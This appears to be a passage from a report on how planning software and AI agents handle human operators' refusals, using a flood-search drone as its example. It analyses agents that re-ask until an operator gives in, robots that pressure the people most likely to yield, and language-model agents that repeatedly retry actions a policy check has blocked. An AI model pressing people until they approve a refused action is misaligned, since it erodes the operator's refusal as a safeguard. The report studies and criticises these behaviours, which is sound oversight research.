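If the search includes refusals from the start, it can waste most of its simulations on long chains of refusals in which nobody rescues anything. Wu and colleagues avoid this by searching twice. The first pass assumes that everyone accepts every plan, which lets it look further ahead. It then multiplies the value of each plan by the chance that everyone will accept it.

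The second pass adds the refusals, working backward from the end of the tree. At each situation, it solves a smaller problem that starts with a proposal and ends when the team accepts one. The first pass has already estimated what each accepted plan leads to, so the second only needs to work out what to propose after each combination of refusals.

The simulations had eight responders and 17 tasks on a 50-by-55 grid, with a limit of three refusals and a refusal cost of 1. The researchers ran each of three planners 1,000 times. One left refusals out of its initial plan and replanned when they occurred, another included them in a single-pass search, and the third used two passes.

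The two-pass planner beat plain replanning by at least 28.3 points at every setting. With 200 simulations per decision, it beat the single-pass search by more than 52.4 points. The paper reports these gains as 16.6% and 30.8%, which are shares of the maximum score of 170, not percentage improvements over the other planner's score. With 200 simulations, the two-pass planner nearly matched the 133.76 that the single-pass search reached with 10,000. That suggests the single-pass search scored about 80 with 200 simulations, so the two-pass planner scored roughly two thirds higher.

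With fewer than 100 simulations, the two-pass planner was only slightly better than the single-pass one. But it took no longer, and plain replanning was much slower than either. The researchers generated the responders' preferences at random and built the rejection model from those preferences, which is much easier than predicting what real people will refuse.

In a pilot study, one group of eight people used plain replanning for half an hour in a disaster exercise similar to the simulation, and a different group of eight used the two-pass planner.

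| | Plain replanning | Two-pass planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 8 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 75% in 19 minutes | 80% in 17 minutes |
| Average health remaining | 80% | 100% |

With one run for each planner, the difference could easily come from the people or from luck, and Wu and colleagues say the pilot wasn't meant to be statistically conclusive. The pilot also never tested the two-pass planner's prepared alternatives on people, because nobody refused its assignments. It instead tested how well the planner could avoid refusals, which the planner did mainly by keeping existing teams together.

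### What the planner misses

The planner learns nothing about the world from a refusal, which could be dangerous in the flood search. After the operator refused Drone 2's flight, the planner would still estimate the chance of danger in Sector B at 0.3, value Drone 4's flight there at +1, and might well propose it next. The update calculated earlier would lower that flight's value to −9.8.

The planner's estimate of what people will accept doesn't change either. In the formal model, the chance of refusal depends on the situation and the plan, but not on what the same people have just refused. A plan with a 40% chance of refusal still has a 40% chance after the team has turned it down, so the planner can propose it again at once. The pilot version improved on this by updating the rejection model as people accepted and refused plans. It could learn that a responder dislikes distant partners,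 for example, but not about a helicopter.

Later work on advice that people may not follow takes a similar approach. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) extends Markov decision processes to cases in which a person follows only some of an algorithm's recommendations, and finds that the best recommendation can differ from the best decision. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns how often a person follows its advice and adjusts the advice accordingly. Both are useful when people have stable habits. But knowing that an operator follows 80% of recommendations doesn't explain why they refused a particular one, and they may have had an excellent reason.

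The assumption that the world does not change during refusals is also questionable. The limit of three applies to each responder separately. If all eight refuse together, they use up their refusals in three rounds. If they refuse one at a time, they can turn down 24 plans before the planner stops accepting refusals. At 20 seconds a round, that would take eight minutes, during which a radioactive cloud or a flood can move a long way. The AtomicOrchid players usually accepted a plan after one or two refusals, so the assumption may have been fair for the game.

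Finally, once everyone has reached the limit, the model forces them all to accept the next plan. This guarantees that the calculation ends, but software can't make a person walk to a target. In AtomicOrchid, players sometimes ignored an instruction without rejecting it. If the operator's approval is supposed to be a safeguard, as it is for the drone, treating the last proposal as accepted removes that safeguard when the operator has objected most.

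### Limits on the number of proposals

Some limit is still necessary, because an agent that can always think of another alternative could keep an operator busy indefinitely. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, the documentation for a tool that schedules and runs automated tasks, describes the opposite approach to that of Wu and colleagues. After a language-model agent produces output, a reviewer can approve it, reject it or ask for changes. By default, the reviewer can ask for changes to the first four versions but must approve or reject the fifth. If they ask for changes again, the task fails without running the model again.

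The task also fails after a rejection at any stage, or if the whole review exceeds any time limit the designer has set for it.

| System | What it counts | Limit | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Refusals by each responder in one decision | 3 in the simulations | The next plan goes ahead once everyone has reached the limit |
| Apache Airflow | Versions the reviewer sees | 5 by default | The task fails if the reviewer asks for more changes |
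| Anthropic's auto mode | Actions that an automated check blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | A person has to approve actions again |

Failing is the safer default when approval is a safeguard, because nothing happens without the reviewer's approval. It can be a bad outcome in a rescue, where people may also be harmed if the agent does nothing. Auto mode brings in a person, which makes sense there because software did the blocking. If a person has been refusing the proposals, handing them the decision means letting them choose the action directly.

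Apache Airflow also applies a reviewer's comments only to the version of the output they were written about. If a task fails for technical reasons and Airflow reruns it, recent releases can reuse the earlier comments, but only if the new output is the same as the one the reviewer read. Otherwise, Airflow prompts the reviewer again.

After a rejection, however, a retry discards the recorded feedback and prompts the model for a new first version. This prevents old comments from distorting new work, but the model may repeat the same fault, and the reviewer will have to object again. The drone agent would lose the information about the helicopter because its last plan for avoiding it failed. A better rule would discard the failed plan but keep what the operator said about the sector.

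Nobody seems to know how many proposals an agent should make. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests ending the agent's turn after several refusals, but doesn't specify how many. It notes that this prevents loops but also cuts off alternatives. The number probably matters less than whether each proposal addresses a different possible objection. If the operator has refused Drone 2 and then a fully charged Drone 4, proposing Drone 5 for the same flight is unlikely to help, but proposing a boat might.

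### Offering several options at once

The agent could also present two or three alternatives together. This saves time if the first one is likely to be wrong, but the operator has more to read.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for two alternatives. Let s be the time that each interruption costs the operator and t the time it takes to read one option. Suppose the operator will accept the first with probability p, and will accept the second if the first is wrong. Offering them one at a time takes (2 − p)(s + t) on average. Offering both together takes s + 2t, which is less whenever:

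s > t × p / (1 − p)

In the earlier example, there was a 60% chance that another drone could go to Sector B and a 40% chance that the sector was dangerous. The agent might offer Drone 4 for Sector B and, in case Sector B is the problem, Drone 4 for Sector C. With p = 0.6, it should offer both at once if an interruption takes more than 1.5 times as long as reading an option. If an interruption takes 10 seconds and each option takes 4 seconds to read, offering both at once takes 18 seconds, while offering them one at a time takes 19.6 seconds on average. If the agent were 90% sure of its first choice, offering them one at a time would take only 15.4 seconds on average.

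The options have to address different objections. If the agent offers drones 4, 5 and 6 for Sector B, a single objection, such as a helicopter in that sector, rules out all three. The agent can also learn something about the original refusal by offering a choice between Sectors B and C, because an operator who picks Sector C may well have been worried about Sector B.

Offering several options makes most sense when the operator has to weigh things that the agent can't compare. Zhou and Zhang give the example of one plan that needs access to sensitive local data and another that discloses data to an outside service. Neither plan is better under every policy, so Zhou and Zhang recommend presenting the adequate plans and stating their trade-offs. The flood agent might similarly offer a fast search that risks losing a drone and a slow one that doesn't.

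Fewer options are better under pressure. Ramchurn and colleagues recommend keeping them to a minimum, and their trials give some support. In the session without the agent, only two of the 43 task instructions that headquarters sent as ordinary messages led to a completed task, partly because players misunderstood them. The agent's short instructions, which players could accept or reject, worked much better. But this simplicity also left players guessing what a rejection would do, so a brief label such as "Keep my partner" or "Keep my target" might have been worth the extra reading.

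A list of options should also include "none of these". Without it, an operator who objects to every option has to choose the least bad one or ignore the agent, and the agent may mistake a reluctant choice for approval.

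## Waiting and proposing the same action again

Some refusals rule out an action only for a while. For example, once the helicopter has left Sector B, the agent can make its original proposal again. If the agent repeats the proposal within seconds, it will probably get the same answer, but if it waits too long, the search may no longer be worth doing.

### When a re-issue is justified

Before the agent asks again, something relevant to the refusal should have changed.

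| Reason for asking again | In the flood search | What the agent should mention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world has changed | The operator gave no reason, but a strong wind has since dropped | The new wind reading |
| New evidence has arrived | Someone phones from a roof in Sector B | The call and when it came |
| The stated obstacle has gone | The operator mentioned a helicopter, which has now left | How the agent knows it has left |
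| The refusal was a postponement | The operator said "Ask me in ten minutes" | That the ten minutes are up |

A new run of the planner doesn't count as a change if it used the same data as the last one.

The agent can't always confirm that an obstacle is gone. If the operator said the helicopter would leave in ten minutes, an agent without a radio knows only that ten minutes have passed. It should therefore ask whether the helicopter has left rather than announce that the air is clear.

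New evidence can justify another request even if it is unrelated to the danger. After an unexplained refusal, the agent put the chance of danger in Sector B at about 0.66, which made the flight worth −9.8. Suppose the phone call raises the value of a safe flight from 10 to 40. The flight is now worth slightly more than zero, so the agent has a reason to propose it again and tell the operator about the call. The operator may still refuse, and should do so if they know the helicopter is there.

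### What an immediate repeat achieves

If nothing has changed, the operator will base the second answer on the same information as the first, so the agent will learn almost nothing by asking again. The main exception is a mistaken click, which the agent can catch by asking once for confirmation.

Repeated requests can also overturn a correct refusal. The flood operator mistakenly approves 10% of unsafe flights. If they judge each request independently, with the same chance of a mistake, an agent that asks about an unsafe flight seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one approval.

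Approval after repeated requests is also weaker evidence that the flight is safe. On the first request, the operator is eight times as likely to approve a safe flight as an unsafe one. Over seven requests, a safe flight is almost certain to be approved at least once, but this is only about twice as likely as for an unsafe flight.

Real answers aren't independent like this. An operator who can hear the helicopter pilot on the radio would probably refuse all seven times. But an irritated or tired operator might become more likely to give in, and the agent couldn't tell whether they had changed their mind or just wanted the requests to stop.

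### Choosing the moment

Suppose a safe search of Sector B is worth 10 at the time of the refusal and loses 0.5 of that value each minute. Each request costs 1, for the operator's time and attention. If the chance of approval after *t* minutes is p(t), a single request at that time is worth:

p(t) × (10 − 0.5t) − 1

The helicopter should leave in about ten minutes, and the agent expects the chance of approval to rise when it does.

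| Minutes after the refusal | Chance of approval | Value of the search | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 10 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 5 | +1.0 |
| 12 | 80% | 4 | +2.2 |
| 16 | 80% | 2 | +0.6 |
| 18 | 80% | 1 | −0.2 |

Asking again immediately is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5. Asking again after 12 minutes, when the helicopter has left, is worth 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2, even though the search has lost more than half its value. After 17.5 minutes, asking again is no longer worth the interruption.

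The impatient agent's figure of −0.5 is optimistic because it assumes that an approved flight would be safe. If the helicopter is still in the sector, any approval is a mistake and the flight is worth −20, so asking at once is worth 0.05 × (−20) − 1 = −2.

An agent that asks on a fixed timer can lose everything it gains by waiting. If it asks every three minutes, it will probably collect three refusals before the twelfth minute. Together they subtract 3, which is more than the 2.2 it can expect from the fourth request. It would do better to wait for an event, such as a report that the helicopter has left, or for the time the operator gave.

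Waiting only makes sense if the task can survive the delay. If the search lost 0.75 of its value each minute instead of 0.5, it would be worth only 1 after 12 minutes, and asking then would be worth −0.2. The agent should in that case look for an alternative straight away. (Aircraft collision-avoidance systems have even less time, and change their advice within seconds.)

The agent will rarely know these probabilities, so after a bare refusal it could reasonably ask when to try again.

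### Using the wait

During the 12-minute wait, the agent could propose that Drone 2 make a short search of Sector C next door, which serves the same goal of finding survivors and keeps the drone away from the helicopter. If that search is worth 3, has a 90% chance of approval, and proposing it also carries a penalty of 1, it adds 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 to the 2.2 expected from Sector B.

The drone has to be back in time, with enough charge for the second flight. If the search of Sector C overruns by four minutes, the agent can't ask about Sector B until the sixteenth minute, when asking is worth 0.6 instead of 2.2. That loss of 1.6 cancels nearly all the benefit of the extra search. It is therefore best to fill a wait with work that the drone can break off early.

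The agent could make a single proposal to search Sector C now and Sector B after the helicopter leaves. This saves the operator an interruption if the agent can find out for itself when the helicopter has left. If it can't, it still needs to check with the operator before entering Sector B.

SyFI TraceLab found that when coding agents waited for any kind of input from a person, roughly 70–80% of the waits ended within five minutes, but waits longer than an hour made up about 90% of the total idle time. Most of these waits probably had nothing to do with a refusal. Still, the results suggest that a coding agent loses little by staying idle for the first few minutes and should look for other permitted work after that.

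### How often to prompt an operator

Frequent requests measurably affect people who supervise several vehicles. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three rates at which an automated planner asked operators to look at a new schedule. The planner offered updated schedules, not ones the operators had refused, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about proposing the same action again.

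In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe the set-up in more detail. Each of the 31 participants supervised two unarmed drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone in a simulation. They had to find moving targets, keep track of them and approve attacks on hostile ones. A green button and a sound alerted them when the planner had a better schedule, which they could accept, modify or reject. The prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and each participant completed a ten-minute session at each interval. The planner could produce a new schedule about every ten seconds, so the researchers held schedules back until the next prompt was due.

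Cummings, Clare and Hart found that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. About 35% of participants also said they found the planner frustrating.

The researchers had asked all 31 participants to look at new schedules when the planner prompted them, but only nine did so consistently. The other 22 ignored some or nearly all of the prompts and performed significantly worse. The nine changed about a third of the schedules they looked at, so they weren't simply obeying the planner.

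The researchers identified the two groups after the experiment rather than assigning people to them, so the experiment doesn't establish that operators should follow prompts. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with military experience tended to dislike unmanned vehicles. Those differences could explain both why the nine cooperated and why they did well.

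To see what these operators contributed, the researchers had one person run 27 more sessions and accept every schedule almost instantly. The nine operators covered up to 30% more ground and found up to 50% more targets than this person did. They made no detectable difference to how well the vehicles tracked targets or how many hostile targets the vehicles destroyed. The planner could handle both tasks by following clear rules or making fast calculations.

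Frequent prompts to replan may have hurt the search partly by keeping the vehicles busy with other tasks, and not only by overloading the operator. In the obedient operator's sessions, accepting a schedule took no thought, yet the area covered still seemed to rise as the interval between prompts grew longer. Cummings, How and colleagues think this is because the vehicles searched when they had no other task, and longer intervals left more time for that.

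A separate experiment shows the effect on operators more clearly. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes a much busier version of the simulation, in which 31 people received prompts every 30 or 45 seconds. With 30-second prompts, they were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the entire mission. Earlier research had found that performance can drop above that level. With 45-second prompts, they exceeded 70% only briefly at the start. The extra work did not significantly improve performance.

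### Letting operators set the interval

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let 29 people set the interval between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or switch the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, which started with the interval set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

Operators changed the setting in 62% of the sessions, but the starting value strongly influenced what they chose. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when they started at 30, 45 when they started at 45, and 93 when they started at 120. But the starting value had no significant effect on how often they looked at a new schedule, so they seem to have had their own preferred pace regardless of the setting.

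The dial did help with workload. In the first experiment, operators were busier when prompts came more often, but with the dial their workload was about the same for all three starting values. Few operators were content to wait the full 120 seconds, and Clare and colleagues suggest they may have been bored.

The dial didn't improve performance overall. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them least well when the dial started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. It isn't clear why the starting value mattered, because the average interval operators chose didn't correlate with any measure of performance, and they looked at schedules about equally often in all three conditions.

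The best rate may also depend on the task. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier report on the same study, found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well.

For the drone agent, this supports letting the operator choose when the agent proposes a refused flight again. The default delay needs care because many people won't change it. If the operator has said the helicopter will be gone in ten minutes, the agent could offer "Ask again in 12 minutes" as the default instead of using the same delay after every refusal.

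### Repeated reminders to clinicians

Medical software provides much more data about repeated requests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

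The study counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For a typical clinician, repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings.

Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when a larger share of the reminders they received were repeats. The likelihood of acceptance fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in that share. This is a relative fall, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept about 18%. Each additional reminder per visit reduced the likelihood of acceptance by 30%. The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect.

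The first response to a reminder was a good guide to later ones:

| First response | Later reminders overridden | Later drug warnings overridden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overridden | 87.9% | 99.9% |
| Accepted | 51.9% | 58.4% |

Repeating a drug warning after an override was therefore almost useless. Repeating a reminder worked about one time in eight, better than the 5% chance assumed for an immediate second request in the flood search. But these repeats could be months apart, and the patient's circumstances or the purpose of the visit might have changed between them.

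The table doesn't show that repetition caused the later overrides. A clinician may have had a good reason the first time, such as a vaccination the patient had received elsewhere, and the same reason would still apply. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't check which overrides were correct, so a higher acceptance rate might not have meant better care.

They tested the idea that people gradually stop responding to any alert they see often. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccinations, which more patients would already have had by late in the season. The evidence fits better with clinicians receiving too many alerts that contained no new information. Changing the colour or wording of a repeated request might make it more noticeable, but it wouldn't make it more informative.

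An operator may dismiss even a useful request if it comes at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study also appeared when a chart was opened. If an operator refuses a proposal within a second of being interrupted, the refusal may mean only that it was a bad time to ask. The agent could reasonably propose the action once more when the operator is less busy, even if nothing has changed in Sector B.

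### Robots that insist or yield

Some robots estimate whether persistence will work on a particular person. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis and colleagues define adaptability as a person's willingness to adopt a strategy the robot demonstrates. The robot can't observe adaptability directly, so it starts with a range of possibilities and updates them as it watches what the person does.

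In one task, a person steers with a joystick while the robot adds its own movements. The person pushes left, but the robot first moves straight ahead to see how they respond. If they change their input to follow it, they are probably adaptable, and the robot can keep guiding them towards the goal it considers better. If they keep pushing left, it learns that they probably won't adapt.

This can lead a robot to insist once and then give way. Suppose the robot thinks the person is 50% likely to be adaptable. Adaptable people follow it 80% of the time and others 10%, so it expects this person to follow 45% of the time. If reaching the better goal is worth 3 and each attempt to insist subtracts 1, the first attempt has an expected value of 0.45 × 3 − 1 = 0.35.

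If the person resists, the chance that they are adaptable falls to 18%, and the chance that they will follow next time to 23%. A second attempt would be worth about −0.3, so the robot yields.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) compares this approach, called mutual adaptation, with two simpler ones. In the first, the robot always heads for the better goal, whatever the person does. In the second, it assumes the person will never adapt and treats both goals as equally good, so only the robot adapts. The researchers expected the first to perform best and the second to earn the most trust, with mutual adaptation in between on both measures.

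Nikolaidis and colleagues report that teams did significantly better when the person and the robot both adapted than when only the robot did, because many people switched to the robot's strategy. Trust ratings were comparable, so the robot's persistence didn't seem to reduce trust much. The experiments covered moving objects together, passing people in shared spaces and joystick control.

These results depend on the robot being right about which goal is better. In the flood search, the agent thinks Sector B is safe because it doesn't know about the helicopter. If it used the same method, it would treat the refusal as evidence about the operator's willingness to adapt and learn nothing about the sector. It would also put the most pressure on the operators who were most likely to give in, whether or not they were right. Under management by consent, an agent can estimate an operator's willingness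 to adapt in order to decide when to stop asking, but it shouldn't use that estimate to choose whom to pressure.

### Software agents that retry

Language-model agents often try an action again after it is denied, especially if they don't know why it was denied. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an automatic policy check that examines each action before an agent can carry it out. No person makes these decisions, so the results don't show how people respond when an agent persists.

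The researchers tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with simulated customers. In one condition, a denial stated only that the action had not taken place. In the other, it also named the rule the action had broken and hinted at what to do next, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

The table counts an action as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried it out.

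| Model | Attempts per denied action, no reason | Attempts per denied action, with reason | Recovered, no reason | Recovered, with reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5 of 307 | 5 of 276 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 | 1.4 | 8 of 141 | 13 of 104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 9 of 56 | 12 of 42 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 9 of 57 | 8 of 46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3 of 59 | 10 of 58 |
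| All models | 1.6 | 1.4 | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The 2B model made 271 blocked calls for 141 denied actions when it was given no reasons, and 144 blocked calls for 104 denied actions when it was given reasons. Across all five models, the share of denied actions that agents recovered rose from 5.5% without reasons to 9.1% with them.

This supports the earlier warning that a bare "denied" makes retries more likely. When given no reason, the largest model retried almost as often as the 2B model, so the problem isn't limited to small models. The smallest model retried about as often with reasons as without and recovered no more actions, although it completed 45.3% of its tasks with reasons and 41.4% without.

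Most denied actions never succeeded in either condition, but that isn't necessarily a failure, because some of them should never have been carried out. If an agent tries to cancel a flight before looking up its details, it can look them up and make the same request again. If the ticket is non-refundable and the airline's rules forbid cancelling it, neither waiting nor more information will help. An agent that receives only "denied" can't tell these cases apart.

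Giving reasons had a less certain effect on task completion. Agents completed 70.9% of tasks with reasons and 68.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and two attempts at the same task could diverge before any denial.

Pointless retries do little harm when software does the checking, because a policy check doesn't get tired or give in. The five models repeated an already blocked action and were blocked again 363 times when they were given no reasons for the blocks, and 193 times when they were given reasons. If a person had been answering, each of those requests would have been another interruption.

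Sankar and colleagues also limit how long an approval lasts. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action in the current state of the system, and the agent can use it only once. If the relevant records change before the agent acts, it needs a new confirmation. The same rule would suit Drone 2. If the operator approves the flight at minute 12 but the drone can't take off until minute 20, the agent should check again before launch, because another helicopter may have arrived.

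## Giving the agent or the task a new assignment

If the operator has just heard about people on a roof in Sector D, they may want to send Drone 2 there rather than change or delay its flight to Sector B. Somebody then has to decide what happens to the search of Sector B.

### Three kinds of re-tasking

The agent can drop its goal and take other work, or someone else can take over the job. The operator can also change the goals or priorities the agent uses to compute all its proposals.

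| Change | In the flood search | Effect on promises to others | Safe state in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent drops the goal | Drone 2 goes to Sector D, and nobody searches Sector B | Somebody must tell everyone who was relying on the search | Drone 2 stays where it is until the operator approves the new flight |
| Someone else takes the task | A boat crew searches Sector B | The promise stands, but the results may come later or in another form | The agent keeps Sector B on its list until the crew accepts |
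| The operator changes the priorities | Occupied buildings now count for more than open ground | Any drone's assignment may change, including those nobody objected to | The drones follow the last approved plan, minus anything the operator has refused |

Suppose an ambulance team is waiting for Drone 2's pictures of Sector B before it chooses a road. If the drone just leaves for Sector D, the team will wait for pictures that never arrive. If a boat crew takes over, the team will get a report by radio, perhaps half an hour later. If the priorities change, the new plan may send the ambulance somewhere else.

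Unlike a drone on the ground, a drone in the air can't wait long for new orders. If Drone 2 has 18 minutes of charge, needs 6 to fly home and keeps 3 in reserve, it can hover for 9 minutes. The operator should approve the return flight in advance, or the drone could run out of charge while it waits for permission. Software has a similar problem if a refusal arrives between two linked steps. An agent that has deleted the old records but not yet written the new ones needs prior permission to restore the old ones.

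### Transfer-of-control strategies

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that mishandled their users' commitments to other people. In 2000, the assistants rescheduled meetings for members of a research group and volunteered them for presentations. An early version sometimes asked its user whether they would make a meeting, then waited indefinitely for a reply while the other attendees sat in the room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

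The researchers replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies. Each is a planned sequence that sets who may decide, for how long, and when to change the arrangements with other people to allow more time. H stands for the human, A for the agent, and D for a change to the arrangements, such as postponing a meeting. A number in brackets is a time limit in minutes. H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide, while H(5)DH(5)A postpones the meeting after the first five minutes and gives the human five more before the agent decides.

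The expected value of a strategy without a D is:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) describes how likely an answer is at time t, EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision made then by whoever is in control, and W(t) is how much the delay has harmed the team by then. A D does some harm itself, but it moves the deadline back, so further waiting does less harm.

In the flood search, suppose the operator has refused the drone flight and somebody must choose another way to search Sector B. A boat crew is due to leave in five minutes. The operator's choice would be worth 10 on average, while the agent's choice, from options it already has permission to use, would be worth 3. The operator is on the radio and has a 50% chance of answering in any five minutes. Keeping the crew on standby for another five minutes loses 4, but delaying their departure so they can refuel loses only 1.

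| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| H(5)A | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 | 6.5 |
| H(10)A | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (6.5 − 4) | 6.25 |
| H(5)DH(5)A | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (6.5 − 1) | 7.75 |

Without the postponement, the agent should take over after five minutes. With it, the agent does better to ask again.

A postponement helps most when the operator's chance of answering is neither very low nor very high. In this example, it adds 1.25 to the value of H(5)A. If the operator had only a 10% chance of answering in any five-minute period, the postponement would reduce the value by about 0.3, and with a 90% chance it would add only about 0.5. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. They also proved that no fixed number of postponements is best in every situation, and they limited their assistants to three per meeting.

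The assistants used these strategies for several months and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Users could also set permanent limits, and some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Such a limit is a refusal with a clear scope, which the assistant could take into account before planning.

These strategies mainly deal with people who don't answer, whereas an operator who refuses has answered. If the operator refuses Drone 2's flight, the agent shouldn't keep asking other officers until one approves it. It can ask them who should search Sector B, because that is a new question. If the sequence ends in A, the agent may choose only among actions it already has permission to take, which excludes the refused flight.

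The person who refused may not know who has a spare boat. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) put the strategy into software that moves around a team of many drones and a few people. The software either finds someone to make the decision or makes it itself.

### Changing the priorities

An operator who keeps refusing proposals may disagree with the agent's priorities. Suppose the agent gives one point for each block of open ground in a sector and one for each occupied building. Sector B has eight blocks and one building, so it scores 9. Sector D has two blocks and five buildings, so it scores 7, and the agent proposes Sector B. If the operator refuses because they want the buildings checked first, the agent may propose the next large stretch of open ground. But if the operator can double the points for each building, Sector D scores 12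 and Sector B scores 10, and later proposals will follow the same preference.

Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested this kind of control with 30 people. Each person supervised four simulated vehicles through two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

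One group used a planner with fixed priorities. Another could choose one priority at a time from five: covering ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A third group could tick any combination. The planner gave ticked priorities a weight of 1 and unticked ones a weight of 0.05, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when unticked so that the planner wouldn't schedule an attack the operator hadn't asked for.

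| | Fixed priorities | One at a time | Any combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average changes per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Planning sessions with at least one change | Not possible | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| Operators who destroyed a target when the orders forbade it | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The three groups did about equally well overall at covering ground and at finding, tracking and destroying targets. People who could choose only one priority found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their orders were to search. But they also had to switch between priorities more often, which Clare and colleagues think probably led to the forbidden attacks.

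Operators who could select any combination of priorities had better situational awareness on some measures. They were more accurate than the fixed-priority group at updating the status of unknown targets after new intelligence arrived. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the group limited to one priority at a time, although their advantage over the fixed-priority group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). They rated their own performance and confidence highest, and the extra controls didn't measurably increase their workload.

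Even so, they weren't significantly more satisfied with the planner's schedules. One of them complained of having to "trick it into doing things", which suggests that the five priorities didn't cover everything they cared about.

Operators in all three groups could still reject or modify a schedule, and Clare and colleagues don't report how often they did. The experiment therefore shows that people can adjust priorities during a busy mission, but not whether doing so leads them to refuse fewer plans.

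An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, reviewed in the same paper, supports the idea that people often judge plans by different priorities from the planner's, although it had only six participants. Participants were encouraged to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time, but they also considered risk and other factors when choosing between plans.

An agent shouldn't change its priorities after a single refusal. If it responded to the helicopter by giving open ground less weight, it would redirect the whole fleet for the wrong reason. After several similar refusals, it could ask the operator, "Should occupied buildings come before open ground?" It should also show the operator which existing assignments would change, because the operator may be thinking only about Drone 2.

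### Headquarters between the planner and the team

In the AtomicOrchid sessions where players refused 11 assignments, headquarters could monitor the whole game but intervene only by text message. Players carried out 5 of the 16 instructions that headquarters sent about tasks and teams. Fischer and colleagues compared those sessions with a later field trial that gave headquarters more control.

In the later trial, headquarters requested each plan from the planner, edited it if necessary and approved it before the players saw it. A player's refusal went to headquarters as a request to change the assignment. Headquarters could also tick a "keep" box to leave an assignment unchanged while the planner reworked the rest. Both trials had two sessions.

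| | Headquarters monitors | Headquarters approves first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Refused | 11 | 1 |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of all targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

Players accepted and completed a larger share of the assignments when headquarters approved them first, but they rescued about the same share of the targets. The main improvement seems to be that headquarters sent fewer instructions that players rejected or didn't complete.

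The percentages also make the later trial look better than it was, because they leave out assignments that headquarters discarded before anyone could refuse them. The planner and headquarters drew up 50 assignments between them, and players completed 56% of these. That is still higher than 41%, but different people took part, and they had a clearer phone display that showed each assignment on a map. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could have affected the comparison.

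The "keep" box worked well in one case where two players were already heading for target 03 but hadn't both tapped "accept". The planner treated them as free and proposed target 06. Someone at headquarters noticed, used the box to keep the original assignment and asked for a new plan. The players carried on, unaware of the proposed change.

Human changes could also make a plan worse. At the start of one session, a headquarters player called the planner's assignments "stupid" and replaced three of the four targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud. Headquarters later had to cancel two assignments, two players died in the game, and the teams completed only one of the three new assignments. Fischer and colleagues suggest the planner should point out possible hazards when someone edits its plan. At other times, headquarters approved plans quickly without discussion and split up teams unnecessarily.

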